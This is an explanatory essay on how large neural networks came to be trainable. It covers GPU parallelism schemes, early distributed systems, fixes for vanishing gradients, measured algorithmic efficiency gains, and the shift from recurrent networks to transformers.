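The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples, then the GPUs average their gradients so all copies change in the same way. This works well as long as the model fits on one card. In 2019 the standard software ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters, even on V100s with 32 gigabytes. The method also needs larger batches (more examples per step) as the number of GPUs grows, and very large batches can slow learning or reduce accuracy, according to *Megatron-LM* (2019).

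Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that most of what these GPUs stored was duplicated. In their system, ZeRO, each GPU keeps only its own share of the weights, gradients and averages and fetches the rest from the other GPUs as needed. With 64 GPUs, this cuts the memory each one needs for these items 64-fold and increases communication between them by half.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. A transformer layer contains pairs of consecutive matrix multiplications. Each GPU takes some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications without data from the others. It then has a partial sum for every output, and the GPUs have to add their partial sums together. Narayanan and colleagues count two of these exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two more during backpropagation. A model with a hundred layers therefore makes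 400 exchanges for each batch, and the GPUs can do little until each one finishes.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of whole layers. The first GPU passes its results to the second, and so on, which takes much less communication. But the last GPU has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first GPU waits at the end while backpropagation works its way back. To shorten the wait, programmers cut each batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. With p GPUs in a row and m pieces, the idle time as a share of the useful time is

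(p − 1)/m

With eight GPUs and eight pieces, the ratio of idle time to working time is 7/8, so the GPUs are idle for almost half of the total time. With 64 pieces, the ratio falls to 7/64, or 11%.

The best method depends on the speed of the links between GPUs. According to Epoch AI, each H100 in a server of eight can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second with the others in that server, but at only 100 gigabytes per second with GPUs in other servers. For the GTX 580, the figures are 8 and 1 gigabytes per second. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used tensor parallelism to split a model with 40 billion parameters across two servers, the V100s ran at less than 5% of their peak speed because they spent nearly all their time waiting for data.

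Narayanan and colleagues combined the three methods according to the speed of the links. They used tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers, then ran several copies of this setup with data parallelism. On 3,072 A100s, a trillion-parameter model trained at 52% of peak speed. A poor combination could halve the speed. The cluster reached 502 million billion FLOP/s, and at that rate the computation used to train GPT-3 would take about a week. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes the same combination for a 530-billion-parameter model.

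### Joining machines in 2012 and 2013

Engineers at Google were splitting networks over many machines in 2012, but they used CPUs. Dean, Corrado and colleagues explained in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* that a GPU typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and gave little speedup when a model did not fit in that memory. Their software, DistBelief, could split one network into as many as 144 parts on different machines and run many copies of it on different data.

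Splitting a small network across machines did little to speed up training. A speech recogniser with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, at only 2.2 times the speed of one. Machines often had to wait for the slowest one. DistBelief also trained several copies of a network at once, and these copies did not wait for each other. Each copy fetched the current parameters from a central store, calculated its gradients and sent them back, so one broken machine did not stop the other copies. The copies therefore worked with slightly outdated parameters. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was little theoretical reason to expect this to work, but it did in their experiments.

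In the best-known run on this system, the same year, a team led by Quoc Le trained a network with more than a billion parameters on unlabelled images from YouTube. The training took three days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. Some of the network's neurons came to respond to human faces or to cats.

Coates, Huval and colleagues thought few researchers could ever obtain a thousand machines, and repeated the experiment with three (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Each machine held four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 gigabytes of memory each. The network had 1.8 billion parameters and trained in a couple of days. Its best neuron told faces from other images 88% of the time, compared with 65% for guessing.

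A GPU of the time could calculate the gradients for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues bought InfiniBand, a type of link used in supercomputers, and its cables were the expensive part of the plan. InfiniBand was nominally 56 times as fast, which would cut the copying time to about a seventh of a second. They also used model parallelism, in which each GPU handled one region of the image, so only values near the borders had to cross the network.

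Coates and colleagues used 16 servers and 64 GPUs to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. A university group had therefore trained a network more than seven times the size of GPT-2 seven years before GPT-3. But it recognised objects less well than the group's smaller network. Its best neuron for faces scored 86.5%, and its best neuron for cats scored 69.4%, down from 73.0% in the smaller network. The group wrote that they had not yet found a combination of algorithm and design that made good use of the extra size.

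They also had little computing power for a network that large. At a trillion FLOP/s each, 64 GPUs can perform at most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three days, about one part in 19,000 of GPT-3's total. By the formula C = 6ND, that is enough to train a language model with 11.2 billion parameters on about 250 million tokens. The corrected scaling law predicts a loss of 3.74 for that model. It predicts a better loss, 3.31, for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, which takes an eighth of the computation. The scaling law describes later transformers, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it explains why fitting billions of parameters into memory in 2013 was not enough to produce a useful large model.

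### Libraries, frameworks and failures

Writing fast GPU code still took specialist skill. The first version of Coates and colleagues' main routine reached 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. To reach 700 to 890 billion, they had to change the structure of the network so that groups of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. They suggested packaging such routines in a library for others to use.

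In 2009 Krizhevsky had to write his own convolution code. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library with tuned versions of convolution and other common steps, so researchers no longer had to write them for each new chip. With frameworks such as Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch, a researcher describes the layers of a network, and the framework works out the backpropagation and calls the fast routines. By 2017, Narang and colleagues could test 16-bit training on six well-known image networks mostly by running public training scripts on modified frameworks.

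Software for models too large for one GPU took longer. *Megatron-LM* appeared in September 2019 and ZeRO a month later, both less than a year before GPT-3. ZeRO let researchers train models of up to 13 billion parameters without dividing any layers by hand. A team with enough V100s in 2017 would have had to write much of this software itself. That would have taken time and skilled people, but Coates and colleagues wrote their own, which shows that it was possible.

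No library has solved the problem of hardware failure. Most large runs keep all copies of the model synchronized, which avoids DistBelief's outdated parameters but means that one failed machine delays the whole cluster. If each GPU fails once in five years, a cluster of 3,072 GPUs has a failure every 14 hours, or about 150 in a three-month run, and a cluster of 100,000 has one every 26 minutes.

Operators guard against failures by saving the state of the training at intervals. The 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages take 12 bytes per parameter, so each saved copy of a trillion-parameter model fills 12 terabytes. After a failure, operators replace the faulty machine, load the last copy and repeat the work done since. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure, but the GPUs spend more time waiting for storage.

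## Methods for training deep networks

The university group that fitted 11 billion parameters onto 64 GPUs in 2013 had no training method that made good use of a network that large. Researchers had had similar trouble with far smaller networks for decades. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007) reports that networks with many layers generally did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Few people had published this because it was a negative result. According to a common account, deep learning had to wait for a series of methods that solved the problem between 2006 and 2016. If so, the first CUDA chips arrived before anyone knew how to train the networks that needed them.

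### Vanishing gradients

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. Without the curve, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. For many years the usual choice was the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function, σ(x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which is greatest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. At x = 5 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of only 0.007. A neuron on a flat part of the curve is called saturated.

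At each step back through the network, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the weights between the two layers and by the slope of the activation function. In the simplest case, with one neuron per layer and every weight equal to 1, ten layers multiply the gradient by at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one millionth. The last layers then learn while the first ones barely change. Larger weights can make up for the small slopes, but they also push neurons towards the flat parts of the curve. If the multiplier for each layer exceeds 1, the gradient explodes instead.

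In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) calculated how gradients shrink as they pass back through wide layers. Programmers usually drew each starting weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer below, which gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n). When all layers have n neurons, each gradient is a sum of n terms, so passing through one layer multiplies its variance by n × 1/(3n), or one third, even if the activation function has a slope of 1. Over ten layers, the typical gradient shrinks about 240-fold. With the logistic function, whose slope is at most 1/4, it shrinks at least 250 million-fold.

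They then trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. One task was to name the one or two simple shapes in a computer-generated image, so the supply of images was unlimited. They compared the logistic function with tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero.

| Activation function and starting weights | Error on shapes | Error on MNIST digits | Error on CIFAR-10 photographs |
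|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% |

The shapes task had nine possible answers, so random guessing would give an error rate of 89%, and the logistic network had learned very little. On digits, the same network's error rate was only about half a percentage point higher than the best network's, so someone who tested only on digits could easily have missed the problem.

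Small initial gradients do not fully explain why the logistic network failed. Early in training, the features in the top hidden layer are random and useless for the task, so backpropagation pushes them towards zero, which reduces their effect on the output. A logistic neuron can only approach zero at the flat end of its curve, where almost no gradient passes to the layers below, whereas tanh is steepest at zero. A logistic network with four hidden layers eventually left this state, but one with five never did. In the tanh networks, gradients shrank from layer to layer at the start, but the pattern reversed soon after training began. The factor of a million therefore describes only the starting condition of an idealised network. Glorot and Bengio wrote that many of their observations remained unexplained.

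### The remedies of 2006 to 2016

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh avoided the long chain of multiplications by training one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model the images without any labels. Its outputs become the training data for the second layer, and so on. This layer-by-layer stage is called pretraining. The programmer then trains the whole network on labelled examples, and the network starts from useful features instead of random ones.

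Glorot and Bengio got much of the same benefit from a formula for setting the starting weights. Signals going up through the network keep their size if the variance of the weights is one over the number of neurons in the layer below, and gradients going down keep theirs if the variance is one over the number in the layer above. They compromised by setting the variance to 2 divided by the sum of the two numbers. For layers of 1,000 neurons, this widens the range of the starting weights from ±0.032 to ±0.055, making them 1.7 times larger. In their measurements, each layer then scaled the signals passing through it by about 0.8 instead of 0.5. After ten layers, about a tenth of a signal remains at 0.8 per layer, compared with about a thousandth at 0.5.

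The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces the S-shaped curve with max(0, x). Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so an active neuron passes the gradient on unchanged, while a neuron with a negative input passes on nothing. *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (Agarap, 2018) credits Nair and Hinton with bringing ReLU into deep learning in 2010. ReLU also made AlexNet quick enough to train.

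Dropout, introduced in 2012, makes it harder for a network to memorise its training examples. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, often half of a layer, so no neuron can depend on particular others being present. AlexNet used dropout in its fully connected layers, which held most of its parameters.

Adam (2014) deals with gradients of very different sizes. The basic training method changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient barely moves. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size:

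change in weight = −η × m/√v

Here m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square, and η is the learning rate, a small number the programmer chooses. If one weight's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 1, then m/√v is 1 for both, so the two weights change at the same rate.

Batch normalisation (2015) keeps signals at a sensible size throughout training, whereas good starting weights do so only at the start. For each neuron, the program calculates the mean and spread of its values over the current batch of examples, subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. Training can set a different scale through two additional parameters per neuron if that works better. Layer normalisation, a variant from 2016, calculates the mean and spread over the neurons in a layer instead of the examples in a batch.

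Residual connections, also from 2015, add a layer's input to its output. If the layer computes F(x), the result is x + F(x), which has a slope of 1 + F′(x). When F′(x) is close to zero, the gradient passes through almost unchanged. Highway networks, published a few months earlier, did something similar with adjustable gates, an idea borrowed from the LSTM. A residual network won the ImageNet contest that year with 152 layers, while AlexNet had eight.

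The 2017 transformer used dropout, Adam, layer normalisation and residual connections, all published within the previous five years. A team that had thought of the transformer's design in 2010 would also have had to invent these methods or find substitutes.

### Measuring what the methods are worth

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of the first practical neural networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. The original had 9,760 parameters and took three days on a workstation to make 23 passes through 7,291 small images. Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds. The original images were lost, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size. The copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

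Karpathy then added newer methods one after another, keeping the size of the network and the number of original images fixed.

| Change | Misread digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Newer loss function | 87 |
| A version of Adam | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors but required almost four times as much training, which in 1989 would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. The largest single gain came from shifting the images, which makes the training data more varied but does not improve gradients. ReLU alone made little difference when Karpathy swapped it into the original network. Training the 1989 version on about seven times as many images, with no new methods, cut the errors to 54. Karpathy left out residual connections and normalisation because they mainly help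 much larger networks. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

The experiment therefore shows that 1989 practice fell well short of the accuracy that was possible, but the network is too shallow to test the claim about depth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much computing successive, larger image networks needed to match AlexNet, using a threshold of 79.1% accuracy under the contest's top-five rule. For each design, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes needed to reach that score.

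Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's level of performance fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, gave an estimated 11-fold gain over the same period. GoogLeNet, from 2014, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet per pass through the training data but needed 11 times fewer passes. EfficientNet, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the arithmetic in each. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a later estimate that the compute needed for image classification halves every nine months.

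The methods described above account for only part of the 44-fold saving. Hernandez and Brown also credit sparser connections between neurons, automated searches for good designs, and networks of a more suitable size for the task. They did not isolate each factor, but they roughly estimate that sparser connections contributed a gain of about 4.3-fold to the 25-fold total up to 2018, which leaves 5.8-fold for batch normalisation and residual connections together. That figure understates how much some newer designs depended on these methods. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from ShuffleNet, an efficient network, they could not get it to learn at all.

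The 44-fold gain depends on small decisions. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would reduce the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for every network except AlexNet, and this change often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. But they measured gains only from AlexNet onward, which excluded any computation that AlexNet's own innovations had saved over earlier designs. They thought this exclusion mattered more and considered 44 an underestimate.

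With the methods of 2019, matching AlexNet would take 44 times less compute than the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP originally used, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP. The largest digit-recognition network of 2010 took roughly that much to train, on one gaming card in five days. A laboratory with the newer methods might have matched AlexNet on a single card in 2010, two years before AlexNet, provided the newer design fitted into the card's one gigabyte of memory and ran on it as well as the digit network did. This 44-fold saving is small compared with the 600,000-fold gap in training compute between AlexNet and GPT-3.

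### Ordinary backpropagation on a fast chip

The digit network of 2010 is the best evidence against the claim that deep networks needed new methods. Cireşan and colleagues trained it without pretraining because they suspected that earlier researchers had not trained deep networks for long enough. They broke the record of a convolutional network that had been pretrained layer by layer. One of their networks had nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and still reached an error rate of 0.44%.

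"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) used starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05, close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for layers of 1,000 neurons. It also used a stretched version of tanh from a 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues, with a slope of 1.14 at zero. By Glorot and Bengio's variance calculation, these choices change the typical gradient by a factor of about 1.04 per layer, so it neither vanishes nor explodes over nine layers. The usual starting weights and an ordinary tanh would have shrunk it about 140-fold.

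The result shows that networks of this depth didn't need pretraining, and that a careful programmer could find suitable weights without a new theory. It is weaker evidence about networks with dozens of layers, or about tasks where the programmer can't produce endless new examples by distorting old ones. Pretraining helped persuade researchers that deep networks were worth another try, but most of them dropped it for image recognition once they had ReLU and large labelled datasets.

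### Whether the methods had to wait for hardware

Researchers can see the value of a method for training deep networks only once they can run deep networks. MIT FutureTech quotes Widrow and Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers were keeping neural networks small. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that backpropagation had disappointed partly because computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. But he also blamed poorly chosen starting weights, which are a problem of method.

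One run of Glorot and Bengio's experiment would have taken about 190 years on LeCun's 1989 workstation. Their networks had about 5 million weights and were trained on 50 million examples, which required about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Based on Karpathy's figures, the workstation performed about 250,000 useful operations per second.

Researchers could have identified the problem of vanishing gradients with little computing power. Measuring how gradients shrink at the start of training takes a single pass through the network, and deriving the formula for better initial weights takes a page of algebra. Sepp Hochreiter described vanishing gradients in 1991. Showing that fixing them was worthwhile required fast hardware, because the small tasks of the time hid most of the benefit. Batch normalisation and residual connections depended more on hardware, because they matter most in networks that nobody could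 have run in 1991.

Some improvements can be measured on small machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and changed one component at a time. Newer activation functions, forms of normalisation and optimisers each cut the computing needed by less than half, and the savings did not appear to grow with scale, so a laboratory with modest equipment could have detected them. But even the older version in their comparison had residual connections and some kind of normalisation, so the experiment doesn't show how a deep network would perform without either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some advances help when compute is limited.

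Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 2010 digit paper, takes the opposing view, that many of the ideas were old and researchers neglected them for reasons other than speed. The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* dates the first deep networks to 1965, convolutional ones to 1979 and the development of backpropagation to between 1960 and 1981. Others were building networks layer by layer with labelled data in 1990, and Schmidhuber's own form of unsupervised pretraining dates from 1991. *The Deep Learning Artificial Neural Networks (NNs)* reports that by 1993 his method had solved tasks requiring more than 1,000 successive steps of computation, on computers about a million times slower per dollar than today's. Schmidhuber is a party to a long dispute over credit for deep learning, but the dates show that slow machines did not stop people from having the ideas or trying them on small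 problems.

Researchers neglected neural networks partly because of fashion. In the 1990s many moved to support vector machines, a rival method that took less skill to use, gave repeatable results and had a better mathematical theory. LeCun recalls in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that colleagues mocked neural networks in those years, and he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002.

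ReLU is the clearest case of an idea that went unused. Kunihiko Fukushima built rectification into neural networks in 1975, and it takes less computation than the logistic function, so using it didn't require faster chips. Researchers avoided it into the early 2000s partly because its slope is undefined at zero, which they believed, without much evidence, would cause trouble. But S-shaped functions may also have worked better in the very small networks of the 1980s, in which case slow computers were partly responsible for this choice as well.

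## From recurrent networks to the transformer

In a convolutional network, a GPU can compute every position of an image at once. The usual neural networks for text did not allow this, because they processed one word or character at a time and each step needed the result of the previous one. Researchers also had less reason to use GPUs for text, because simple word counts already predicted text fairly well.

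### Word counts and the first neural models

An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it. A trigram model, for example, counts how often each word followed each pair of words in the training text, and falls back on shorter sequences when a pair is new. Training is mostly counting, so engineers could run it over trillions of tokens on ordinary computers. But the model doesn't represent which words are alike, so a sentence about a cat walking through a bedroom doesn't improve its predictions about a dog running through a room.

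*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) described a neural network that learned a list of up to 100 numbers for each word. Words with similar roles ended up with similar numbers, so each training sentence also improved the predictions for many related sentences. The network used the lists for the last few words to calculate the probability that each word in the vocabulary would come next. It beat the best n-gram models on two collections of text, and did better still when combined with a trigram model.

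The improvement required a lot of computation. An n-gram model can look up the probability of a single word, but the network had to score the whole vocabulary before it could give a probability to any word. With 17,000 words and 100 hidden units, that takes 1.7 million multiplications per prediction. Bengio and colleagues spread the work over parallel CPUs. Their network also had a fixed window, so anything more than a few words back had no effect on the prediction.

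### One step per token

A recurrent network has no fixed window. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises the text so far, and updates it at every token:

h_t = tanh(W₁x_t + W₂h_(t−1) + b)

o_t = W₃h_t + c

Here x_t represents token number t, h_t is the hidden state after that token, and o_t contains one score for each possible next token. The network learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and the constants b and c. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

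The GPU needs h₂ to calculate h₃, and h₁ to calculate h₂. A text of T tokens therefore takes T successive steps, however many cores the chip has. Backpropagation goes through the same steps in reverse, so gradients vanish over a long text as they do in a very deep network.

A GPU can still process many texts side by side. At each step it reads each weight in W₂ from memory and uses it in B multiplications and B additions, where B is the number of texts in the batch. The GTX 580 needed about 33 operations per number read from memory to stay busy, so 17 texts were enough. An H100 needs about 600 operations, or 300 texts, unless it can keep the weights in faster on-chip memory. Each text also needs memory for its intermediate results, and Vaswani and colleagues point out that this limits how many long texts fit in a batch. Recurrent networks became a worse match for GPUs as arithmetic speed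 grew faster than memory speed.

In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues built a recurrent network that predicted words. *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) cited it as one of the few successful large recurrent networks. The paper's own network predicted the next character. It had 4.9 million parameters and trained for about five days on eight GPUs with 4 gigabytes of memory each, or about 40 GPU-days. AlexNet, a year later, was twelve times larger but trained in about 11 GPU-days.

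The researchers kept the GPUs busy by cutting the text into sequences of 250 characters and giving each GPU 300 at a time. Their training method also made only a few large updates, each based on 12 million characters, which made the work easier to divide among the GPUs.

On Wikipedia text, the network needed 1.60 bits per character, a measure of loss, compared with 1.66 for the best earlier single method and 1.51 for PAQ, a compression program that combined many simple predictors. The network could close a bracket it had opened 30 characters earlier, which a count-based model could do only by storing sequences of 31 characters. Sutskever and colleagues suggested that a network with billions of connections might perform better by brute force alone, though it would need considerably more computing power.

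### A billion parameters in 2016

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) introduced a shared test with about 0.8 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 793,471 words. Researchers reported their results as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

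| Model | Year | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram counts | 2013 | 1.8 billion | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network combined with 9-gram features | 2013 | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| Recurrent network alone | 2015 | 4.1 billion | 68.3 |
| LSTM | 2016 | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

As late as 2015, a recurrent network with billions of parameters did slightly worse than a model based on counts of word sequences. The LSTM in the last row comes from Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and discards, which helps it retain information over many steps. To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary during training, they compared the correct word with a sample of 8,192 others, which cut the computation in the output layer about 100-fold.

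They trained on 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs. A smaller version beat the previous record after two hours, and the best model took three weeks to train. Larger models performed better, and the best were the largest that fitted in a GPU's memory. Adding n-gram predictions now helped very little.

This network had 1.04 billion parameters, which made it a large language model by the usual definition three years before GPT-2. But 820 million of them were in the output layer, which held about a thousand numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The benchmark's sentences were also in random order, so a model could learn almost nothing about how one sentence leads to the next.

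A K40 has a peak speed of about 4.3 trillion FLOP/s. If the program reached a third of that, the run took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 160 times as much as AlexNet. So by 2016 a well-equipped company could already use a lot of computing to train a recurrent language model.

### How a transformer processes a whole text at once

Attention is a calculation that lets a network combine information from any positions in a text. Earlier translation systems nearly always used it alongside a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network.

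For each token, the transformer multiplies the token's list of numbers by three learned matrices. The results are called the query, the key and the value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first, and the value holds the information to pass on. With all the queries stacked as rows of a matrix Q, the keys as rows of K and the values as rows of V, the formula is

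Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged, and d_k is the length of each query and key. QKᵀ contains the score for every pair of tokens. Longer queries and keys tend to give larger scores, and large scores push softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. Dividing by √d_k prevents this.

In the text "the cat slept", with d_k = 4, the query for "slept" might be (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys might be (0, 1, 0, 0) for "the", (2, 0, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 1, 1) for "slept". Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the products gives scores of 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

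If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "slept" is

0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.91)

Most of the information passed to "slept" comes from "cat". With a query of (1, 2, 0, 0) for "cat", the full set of weights is as follows.

| Output for | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
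| "slept" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The zeros are there because a language model must not use later words to predict earlier ones. The program sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, and softmax turns them into zeros. Training can then use every position at once. The first row helps to predict "cat", the second "slept", and the third whatever comes next. No row depends on another, so the GPU computes all three with the same matrix multiplications.

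The original transformer performed eight such calculations in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned matrices. A small two-layer network then processed every position separately. The model stacked six copies of this arrangement. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model also added numbers that encode each token's position.

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million scores, and one of 2,000 tokens has four million. For T tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, attention takes on the order of T²d operations per layer, while a recurrent layer takes about Td². Attention therefore takes fewer operations when T is smaller than d. This was usually the case for the original transformer, which had d = 512 and worked on single sentences.

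The more important difference for a GPU is the number of successive steps, which depends on the length of the text in a recurrent network and on the number of layers in a transformer. Attention also connects any two tokens directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information through every step between them. These advantages apply to training. A transformer still generates text one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

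ByteNet and ConvS2S, two translation systems that slightly preceded the transformer, also processed all positions of a sentence in parallel. They used convolutions, so they needed several layers to connect distant words.

### From translation to GPT-3

Vaswani and colleagues trained their transformers on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, the generation before the V100. The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. The larger one scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, which came from averaging the predictions of several convolutional networks.

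OpenAI used the design for language modelling a year later, with GPT-1.

| Year | Model | Design | Parameters | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Bengio and colleagues | Fixed window | Millions | Parallel CPUs | Beat n-gram models |
| 2011 | Sutskever and colleagues | Recurrent | 4.9 million | 8 GPUs, 5 days | Mostly grammatical text with little meaning |
| 2016 | Jozefowicz and colleagues | LSTM | 1.04 billion | 32 GPUs, 3 weeks | Cut the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 |
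| 2018 | GPT-1 | Transformer | 117 million | 8 GPUs, 1 month | Records on 9 of 12 language tasks after further training |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Transformer | 1.5 billion | Not published | Some tasks without further training |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Transformer | 175 billion | Cluster of V100s | Many tasks from a few examples in its input |

OpenAI put GPT-1's training compute at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, also assuming a third of peak speed. That is about the same as the 2016 LSTM. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on passages from whole books instead of shuffled sentences, then adapted it to other tasks. The large increase in compute came after the switch to the transformer, with GPT-3 using nearly 4,000 times as much as GPT-1.

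### How much computing the transformer saved

Researchers express the transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same loss. In November 2025 Gundlach and colleagues published a direct test. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. For each design they fitted a curve through the best losses at each level of compute:

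Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. Ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the gap between them widens with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the factor was about 77. A transformer with older components, similar to the 2017 original, had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference in slope came from the transformer itself, not later refinements.

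The larger figures depend on extrapolating the LSTM's curve beyond the data. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the formula C = 6ND. The fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a gain of 77 at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the compute of the largest run. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the gain of 77 falls to roughly 50 when the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller and rises to roughly 120 when it is 25% larger.

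The LSTM was also a modest baseline, with a single layer, while the largest transformer had 16. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results at every size, but acknowledge that a much more thorough search for good settings might have helped the LSTM. However, their texts were only 128 tokens long, which may hide part of the transformer's advantage. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a text but fell behind on later ones.

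Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used published results instead of new experiments to estimate the transformer's gain. They fitted a scaling law to about 230 models, 103 of them transformers, and allowed the loss to be lower by a fixed percentage for transformers. The estimated reduction was 4.6%, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

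This method gives almost the same gain at every scale, 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵, because the fitted law uses the same exponents for all designs. The method therefore could not have detected the widening gap in the later experiment. Ho and colleagues also did not control for the length of the texts.

Estimates from translation are higher. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translation system with 61 times less compute. Some of that gain came from other improvements made in the three years between the two systems. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain. Ho and colleagues mention this translation result, but their own estimate is 7.2-fold.

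*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gets its figure of 20 to 50 by comparing the original transformers with groups of earlier convolutional translation networks. Training several networks takes several times as much compute as training one, and comparing single models for English to German gives smaller ratios. Google's recurrent system took 7 times as much compute as the smaller transformer, and ConvS2S took 3 times as much. Both translated less well than the transformer, so these ratios are minimum values for its gain in efficiency.

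| Source | Gain | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9, 29 and 77, rising with scale | One-layer LSTM | New training runs |
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | Mostly recurrent networks | Statistics on published models |
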